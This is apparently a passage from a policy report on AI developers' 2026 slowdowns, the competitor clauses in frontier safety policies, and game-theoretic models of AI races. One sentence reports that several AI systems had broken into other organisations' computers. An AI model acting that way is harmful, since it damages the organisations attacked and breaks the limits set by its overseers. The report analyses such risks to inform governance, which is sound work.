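Some news reports conflated this delay with other measures in the same essay. For example, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports the measures separately. Anthropic will start pretraining its next model at least six weeks late. Separately, it is holding back the general release of some frontier models until its systems for detecting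 misuse are good enough. It also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

The hold on releases is close to a cap at the level a developer can show to be safe, because it lasts until a safeguard meets a standard. But Anthropic sets that standard and decides when the safeguard has met it.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mynavi News adds that particularly sensitive models must now run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Amodei expects continued smaller-scale research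 to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, which cites a footnote to the essay.

The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, partly answers this. In that filing, on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something in the schedule moved. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it in an essay about slowing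 the industry.

The other answer is that METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with what the company calls "employee-like access". Such an evaluator could in principle confirm when a training run was due and when it started. But the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not provided all the access that phrase implies, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

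### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other experiment is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build its successor. Once the company has approved the model for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security work during the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it keeps the loop in which AI speeds up AI development from running out of control, and gives people time to study a model before it contributes to the next one. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

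A two-week wait slows research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than its predecessor did, a 14-day wait sets research back by about three days (0.2 × 14 = 2.8), and a 90-day wait by 18. The setback grows with the size of the jump between models, so the wait matters most when a new model is much better at research than the last one, which is also when people have most reason to study it before using it.

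In Gan's simulations, a stronger version of this rule slightly raised total danger when a follower was racing, but a two-week wait is probably too short to raise or lower it much.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody has committed to checking the 14 days, logging which jobs used the new model or publishing the log. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as capability and which as safety, although Amodei suggests that an evaluator could make that judgment. Amodei's own essay gives the objection some support, since he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

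### What rivals released in the meantime

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects hostile reactions to Amodei's essay. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Neon came out more than three weeks after Anthropic told investors about its delay. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

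Anthropic kept releasing models after OpenAI's pause began. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause and ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, the month Anthropic had originally planned to start pretraining their successor. In China, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November.

These releases support the claim that rivals keep going when one developer slows, but they do not show that anyone sped up to exploit a pause. Frontier models take months to build, so a model released in October was well under way before OpenAI stopped in September. If Anthropic's delay gives its competitors an opening, the effect will appear in models released in 2027.

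Amodei hopes for the opposite effect, a "Race to the Top" in which one company's restraint spreads to the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he thinks this works. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi suspects that candidates sometimes name a practice because it helps them fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance.

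Embedded evaluators are the best recent example of a practice spreading between developers. Anthropic committed to them first, and OpenAI followed. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller burden than postponing a training run. OpenAI's halts came before Anthropic's delay and had their own causes, so there is no good basis for saying that either company copied the other's pauses.

### What the slowdowns cost

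OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size and leaves out the training it postponed. Monitoring continues after the pause, and OpenAI estimates that it takes computing equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. The company later described its September pause as a competitive disadvantage, which is plausible, but the claim also makes the company look responsible.

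Amodei likewise wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's commercial releases and to its internal use of new models. In its S-1, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. But its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

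However, the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced funds that track them to buy shares. There were also unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. Investors may also have read the essay as good news about Claude. Amodei wrote that the company was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude had helped it write faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, according to Mynavi News.

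Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale throughout, so delaying a training run had not yet reduced its revenue. The Mythos hold is a better case for measuring commercial cost, because it kept a finished model off the general market for about four months. Amodei admitted a real cost when he spoke of a lost lead, but he gave no figure either.

### Six weeks against the leads

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. The table compares the length of each slowdown with a three-month lead, to represent a close American competitor, and a seven-month lead, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models.

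| Slowdown | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 12% | 5% |
| OpenAI's August halt of some training | 2 weeks | 15% | 7% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | at least 6 weeks | 46% | 20% |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | about 4 months | 133% | 57% |

These percentages overstate the loss, since some research continued in every case and the Mythos hold affected a release, not a training run. Even so, a six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic could absorb that more easily than most developers because its Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis ranking when Amodei announced the delay.

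A six-week delay also gives up more progress than it used to. METR researchers who worked inside Anthropic from August to October estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a full six-week stop gives up as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier. Across METR's range, the equivalent is about eight to 18 weeks. The estimate is shaky because METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret.

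A short stop does less lasting harm to the leader when the follower mostly copies. In the round-number example from Gan's model, where the leader starts six months ahead, a complete six-week halt shrinks the gap from 100 points to about 79. When the leader restarts at full speed, the follower has less to copy than before and advances more slowly, so the leader regains half of the lost ground in about five months. A competitor that relies on its own research would not slow down in this way, so the leader would get the six weeks back only by working faster afterwards, or if the rival stopped too.

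## Company clauses that tie restraint to rivals' conduct

OpenAI and Anthropic did not make their 2026 slowdowns depend on what rivals did, but their written safety policies contain competitor clauses, which change a company's duties according to how rivals behave. Some clauses allow a company to relax its safeguards when a rival is careless. Others require it to do more when its rivals are careful, or when they are too far behind to benefit from a delay. In every clause discussed here, the company itself decides whether the condition is met.

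### Anthropic's pledge before 2026

In the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy matched levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon required ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-backed thieves.

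If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. If the safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

Anthropic also promised to compare each new model during pretraining with the model that had triggered the higher security standard. Once the new model was equally capable, training would pause until the required security was in place. This capped capability at the level the company could show to be safe, in training as well as release. The limit on training was narrower, however, because training could resume once security was adequate, even if the safeguards against misuse were not ready. Anthropic wrote that it should rarely need the stronger restrictions.

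### The exit that was already there

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic already wrote that it might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency" (quoted in Williams and Freund), for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, had the much broader footnote described earlier, under which it was enough for a rival to be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

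According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the rival's conduct also had to pose a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to a danger that already existed. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The footnote did not specify what evidence about the rival would be enough, or how far the safeguards could fall.

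Exits of this kind were part of the original idea. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the concept of a responsible scaling policy in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay giving his personal views, he reproduces METR's advice from that time. A developer could keep scaling if it thought the risk from others was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exit and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR's version was stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which did not require the company to exhaust other options first.

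The earlier versions allowed Anthropic to leave its commitments, and the company could rewrite the policy at any time. Its staff often gave a different impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the lines were clear, not that they would never move. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that many statements from 2023 and 2024, including some of his own, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

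### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped the company's pledge to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. It divided the old commitments into a plan that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do and a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

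The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is greatest for AI that can do the work of top research teams. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most capable states, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security close to Level 4 on the five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. It does not promise to reach the recommended level before continuing.

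Two regular publications are meant to compensate. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's safety goals, which are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the danger from its models and explains why the company went ahead.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund say the main change is the starting point. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker ones, which the company will strengthen only if others do so or if it has a clear lead.

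Anthropic's main reason was the ceding argument discussed earlier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A second reason was that the old policy discouraged honest findings, because a company that must stop, perhaps for years, whenever it finds that a model has crossed a line has a strong motive to avoid finding this.

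Anthropic can still argue that other developers are just as dangerous, but doing so now requires more disclosure and wider approval. If the company thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies its own next step partly by saying that it adds little, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its judgement, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report by themselves, but if the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve it too.

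### The three commitments in force

The clauses about rivals in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, are now in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" and cover three situations.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
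- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If it has strong evidence that a rival's measure is significantly better than its own, and could adopt something as good at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't have to delay anything.

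The two commitments that can force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Models meet that definition if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also meet it if the company sees or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and the doubling suggests that progress will keep accelerating. In July, Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company says it is trying to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and has found this difficult to define.

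These commitments therefore can't delay anything until AI is transforming AI research. In Gan's simulations, a leader that paused at the start of the dangerous period did far better than one that slowed when its systems were already very capable. The clause about a clear lead is also hard to meet, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. Anthropic may top every ranking and still lack clear evidence that nobody else will "soon" have a comparable model.

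Anthropic can still pause for other reasons. In April it added a statement that it might pause even when none of the three situations applied, and it later wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The training delay of November 2026 was one such decision, which Amodei could make without a competitor clause. The appendix would also have allowed him to decide not to delay.

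### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy since February 2025. He says the old design was faulty, and denies that sudden danger or a recent loss of hope in regulation prompted the rewrite. He says such policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that could later become law, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary industry-wide pause was never a main goal.

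He thinks the policy did the first of these well when a target was ambitious but achievable. He believes that without the ASL-3 standard, many departments at Anthropic would not have cooperated on preventing users from extracting help with chemical and biological weapons. But for the next levels, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in that time without a pause, possibly for years, or something close to it. RAND had written that its own highest security level was not currently possible. Staff therefore had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

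He also argues that a pause would not work as a warning. There is a wide grey zone between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He predicts that a company that stopped in that zone would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

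Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry in February 2026. He writes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. But they would do the same in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by racing while the other holds back. His claim rules out conditional restraint only if those companies would also reject a joint halt, as they would in the deadlock game described earlier. Seven months later the heads of the biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. This is some evidence that the companies would accept a joint halt, although endorsing one is much easier than observing it.

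He is similarly cautious about the new clauses, saying that they are meant to signal intentions and that solving a coordination problem would take a different mechanism. Anthropic often can't tell how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He therefore opposed a stronger rule requiring the company to pause unless it had positive evidence about its competitors, since it might then have to stop when nobody thought stopping was a good idea.

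### The objections

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and honoured it, which by its own reasoning meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exit, which would have encouraged it to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Instead, it dropped the pledge openly and published more. Williams and Freund had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept.

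Their objections mostly concern the pledge's effect on others. If Anthropic had paused under it, they argue, governments and competitors would have had a costly signal that the danger was serious. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Karnofsky disagrees with them on this factual question, and events in November 2026 offer a little evidence. When Amodei announced the training delay, nobody influential treated Anthropic as deluded, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own within hours. But by then several AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, so people were far readier to listen than in February.

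Critics also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. It could at least have made easy unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. The company still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review is required only under narrow conditions.

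thezvi accepts that the old policy was unworkable and gives Anthropic credit for admitting it in advance, but he says that it broke promises people had relied on. Some had taken jobs there or supported the company because of them. He reports a prediction market that Habryka opened on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause, which had fallen to about zero. People will now discount the new commitments as well, he argues, including those about competitors, and this makes agreements between companies, or between companies and governments, harder to reach. This cost doesn't depend on whether the new policy is better, which he treats as a separate question.

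He also thinks a company should state plainly when a commitment depends on others. The old footnote read like a provision for emergencies, while the new policy allows Anthropic to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else does. He expects other companies' conduct to become an excuse for going ahead whatever the risk, and dismisses the promise to match careful competitors as a promise to be "as responsible as the least responsible major rival".

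That criticism is partly right. Anthropic has to match its competitors only if all of them can make a strong case for safety, so the least responsible one can release it from the duty by failing to do so. But when the duty applies, all of them can make that case, so the standard Anthropic has to match is high.

Karnofsky's argument about incentives is probably the strongest on either side, since even critics of the rewrite grant that a ruinous penalty for an honest finding discourages honest findings. The argument also applies to the rules that replaced the pledge, because a company that must delay if it concludes that it is clearly ahead has a reason to conclude that its competitors are close. This incentive is weaker than the one under the pledge, since the company can also escape the delay by losing its lead, but the same people still make the judgement.

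### What other developers have written

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has an exit clause with more conditions than Anthropic's old one. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area of risk. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

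Google DeepMind made dependence on rivals' conduct central to its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It argued that some protections do society little good unless every developer of comparable systems adopts them. It presented these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later, and gave much more detail about what it would do in the meantime.

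Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, depends less visibly on rivals. Meta reserved its strictest category, in which it would stop development, for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the scenario possible, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely, and it would not need a separate exit clause to continue development.

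OpenAI's 2018 Charter had a clause of the opposite kind, which is absent from the company's newer principles. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building AGI and to help it instead. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise could take OpenAI out of the race altogether if a rival was careful, but did not free it from any commitment because of a rival's carelessness. But to act on the promise, OpenAI would have had to judge a competitor both safer and closer to success than itself, which few companies would do willingly.

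The table sets the clauses side by side. Each company judges its own trigger.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | What changes | Minimum kept | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Not stated | May lower its safeguards | Not stated | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
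| Anthropic now, clearly ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no rival soon will | Clear evidence | Delays until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead | Its company plan | None specific to the clause |
| Anthropic now, careful rivals | All rivals with such models can argue strongly that risk is contained | Strong evidence | Matches or exceeds them, delaying if needed | The rivals' overall protection | None specific to the clause |
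| Anthropic now, better safeguard elsewhere | A rival has a significantly better measure at comparable cost | Strong evidence | Tries to match it, without having to delay | Its company plan | None specific to the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | May lower its safeguards if overall risk does not meaningfully rise | More protection than the rival | Public acknowledgement and supporting information |
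| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Not stated | May not adopt the recommended protections | Not stated | None specific to the clause |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful project is close to building AGI | Typically a better-than-even chance within two years | Stops competing and helps | Does not apply | Case-by-case agreements |

### Safeguards of 10, 8 and 3

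To compare the rules, suppose that three developers, A, B and C, have equally capable systems and that their safeguards score 10, 8 and 3 on an invented scale. Each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is one percentage point for every point its score falls below 10, independent of the others. A's chance is zero, B's is 2 per cent and C's is 7 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is about 9 per cent.

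Under a rule tied to the weakest rival, a developer may lower its safeguards as long as they stay better than that rival's. A and B can then both drop to just above 3, say 3.1. They don't have to, but safeguards cost money and slow down products, so each will be tempted. If both do, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 19 per cent, although C has changed nothing and both can truthfully say they are safer than C.

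If B follows a rule of matching the strongest, B rises to 10 and the total falls to 7 per cent, all of which comes from C. If C also adopted the rule, the total would fall to zero.

A rule that binds only a clear leader binds nobody when no developer is clearly ahead, and otherwise its effect depends on who leads. If A leads, it must stay at 10, as it was already doing, and the total remains 9 per cent. If C leads and has adopted the rule, it must rise to 10 before going further, and the total falls to 2 per cent. But a developer content with a 3 is the least likely to have adopted the rule.

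| Rule | A | B | C | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 8 | 3 | 9% |
| A and B stay just above the weakest | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3 | 19% |
| A and B match the strongest | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7% |
| Only a clear leader is bound, and A leads | 10 | 8 | 3 | 9% |
| Only a clear leader is bound, and C leads and has adopted the rule | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2% |

OpenAI's clause sets the same minimum as the rule keyed to the weakest rival, but it also rules out a meaningful increase in overall risk, which could prevent the fall in safeguards. A rise from 9 to 19 per cent is meaningful, so OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards where they were. But if the weakest developer's carelessness alone determines whether a catastrophe happens, the risk is 7 per cent before and after, and A and B could both lower their safeguards under the clause. A company that wants to use the clause therefore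 has a motive to believe that its own contribution to the risk doesn't matter, and Conitzer's two extreme cases depend on the same claim.

If B had Anthropic's present commitments, it would have to try to reach 10 because of A's better safeguards, provided that the cost was comparable, but it would not have to delay a model in the meantime. The stronger duty, to match careful competitors and delay until it did, would not apply to B because C could not make a strong argument for safety. One laggard is enough to lower the minimum under OpenAI's clause and to suspend the stronger duty under Anthropic's. The old Anthropic footnote named no minimum, so it would have been looser than either clause if C's conduct posed a serious risk to the world.

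### Being released from restraint and offering it

A developer can promise to hold back unless a rival races, or to hold back if a rival also holds back. The two promises would be equivalent if information were perfect and both sides were already restrained, but they differ when information is poor or everyone is already racing.

Anthropic's old policy required it to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival was careless, so it stayed bound if it knew nothing about the rival's safeguards. The present appendix binds it only if it has strong evidence that the rival is careful, so it is no longer bound when it lacks that information. Developers know little about one another's unreleased models, so this change of default probably matters more than the change of wording. It also means that a rival that hides its safeguards can now leave Anthropic unbound.

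A clause that only releases a company from restraint doesn't help when every company is already racing, because none of them is restrained. An offer to show restraint if others do can get it started. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes closest to such an offer, since a competitor that improves its safeguards may lead Anthropic to improve its own. But no competitor can trigger the promise alone, because Anthropic is bound only if all of them are careful. If two companies both adopted the clause, they could both race indefinitely without breaking it, each waiting for evidence of the other's care, or they could both be safe. These are again the two equilibria of the assurance game, and the clause doesn't help the companies move from the worse one to the better one.

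The two kinds of clause also give a rival different reasons for restraint. In this report's first table, a rival gets 4 by racing against a developer that holds, and 3 if both hold. If the rival knows that the developer will race in response, it chooses between 3 from joint restraint and 2 from joint racing once the developer responds. A release clause could therefore deter a rival that knew about it and expected a quick response. The published release clauses are poorly suited to deterrence. Anthropic wrote that it "might" lower its safeguards, and OpenAI that it could adjust them. Neither company addressed its clause to a particular rival or said how quickly it would respond.

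A release clause can also be triggered by mistake. Suppose two developers each hold back under Anthropic's old footnote, and one wrongly concludes that the other has weakened its safeguards. It lowers its own, which gives the other a real reason to do the same. Neither Anthropic's footnote nor OpenAI's clause specifies how the safeguards would be restored once the mistake was discovered. An offer of restraint in return for restraint would need to cover that case, and to specify which competitors it was addressed to, what level of safeguards it required and what evidence would count as acceptance.

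## Models in which each side chooses once

Company clauses sort rivals only into careful and careless, but a developer can cut safety by a little or a lot, and how much it cuts should depend on how close its rivals are. In a one-shot model, each side decides once how careful to be, or whether to race at all, without seeing the others' choices. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages below indicate which factors raise or lower the risk, not how large it is.

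### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

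A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

No team in this model can decline to build. The nearest thing to a capability cap is full safety, which lowers a team's score by one point.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. By going just below, it gets almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Cutting safety to win therefore pays the follower when

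s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. Above that level the leader loses the race, and below it the leader takes extra risk for nothing, since it is already winning. So it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get nearly 0.4, more than the 0.3 it would get if the leader won. The race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If both chose full safety, they would get 1 and 0.5, but the follower would break that arrangement because it could win with a safety level just under 0.8.

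The paper doesn't cover a leader that commits itself to full safety in advance, but its payoffs imply that the follower would then win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the chance of disaster would be about 20 per cent instead of 60. The leader's payoff would be half of 0.8, or 0.4, the same as it got from racing. A lone cap makes everyone safer here because the follower needs to cut its own safety very little to beat a leader that has slowed down. But this depends on there being only one follower. If a third team has a capability of 0.55, the leader's restraint leaves two teams that are 0.05 apart. The stronger of them can keep a safety level of only 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. The case with three teams is probably more relevant, since the leading American companies are close together in capability.

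### Enmity, numbers and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge. If teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and its win is now more dangerous. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). In both cases the safety level can't exceed 1.

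The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when μ is 2, meaning the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

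Less enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk, because it narrows the gap between the top two. The one exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut safety, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

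Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. It is usually highest when everyone's capability is public, because two teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, however, public knowledge can be safer than private. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent with public knowledge and 56 per cent with private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and, in some cases, keeping private knowledge secret, though they concede that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Any conditional or collective cap depends on knowing what rivals are doing, so this finding would be a serious problem for such caps if it held generally.

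### Sharing the prize

Enmity in this model is partly financial, and companies could reduce it by contract. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the race above.

Suppose that, with the same two teams, the winner must donate half the prize, and both teams value a donated prize at 0.8, compared with 1 for winning and keeping it. A safe victory is then worth 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 to the winner and 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 to the loser. The loser gets 72 per cent of what the winner gets, up from 50 per cent, so the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The follower has less to gain by cutting safety to win, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.72.

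The chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 per cent. The leader's payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.47, because the greater chance of obtaining the prize outweighs having to share it. With a pledge of about 65 per cent, the leader would choose full safety.

Bova and colleagues find that the more dangerous the race is, the more willing firms are to join a clause that commits the winner to donate some or all of the prize. In their standard case, firms that don't yet know who will lead gain from pledging the entire prize, as long as they think donating it is no more than about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. A firm that later takes the lead would want a weaker clause, but would rarely prefer none.

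This assumes that every competitor signs and that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues address the first assumption by having the clause take effect only once everyone has joined. The second is harder to guarantee, because a company with such a powerful AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, which is true, but the incentive doesn't give them a way to do it. A windfall clause also doesn't address enmity that isn't about profit, which probably limits its use between rival states.

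### Two states that race or pause

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, drops that assumption. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

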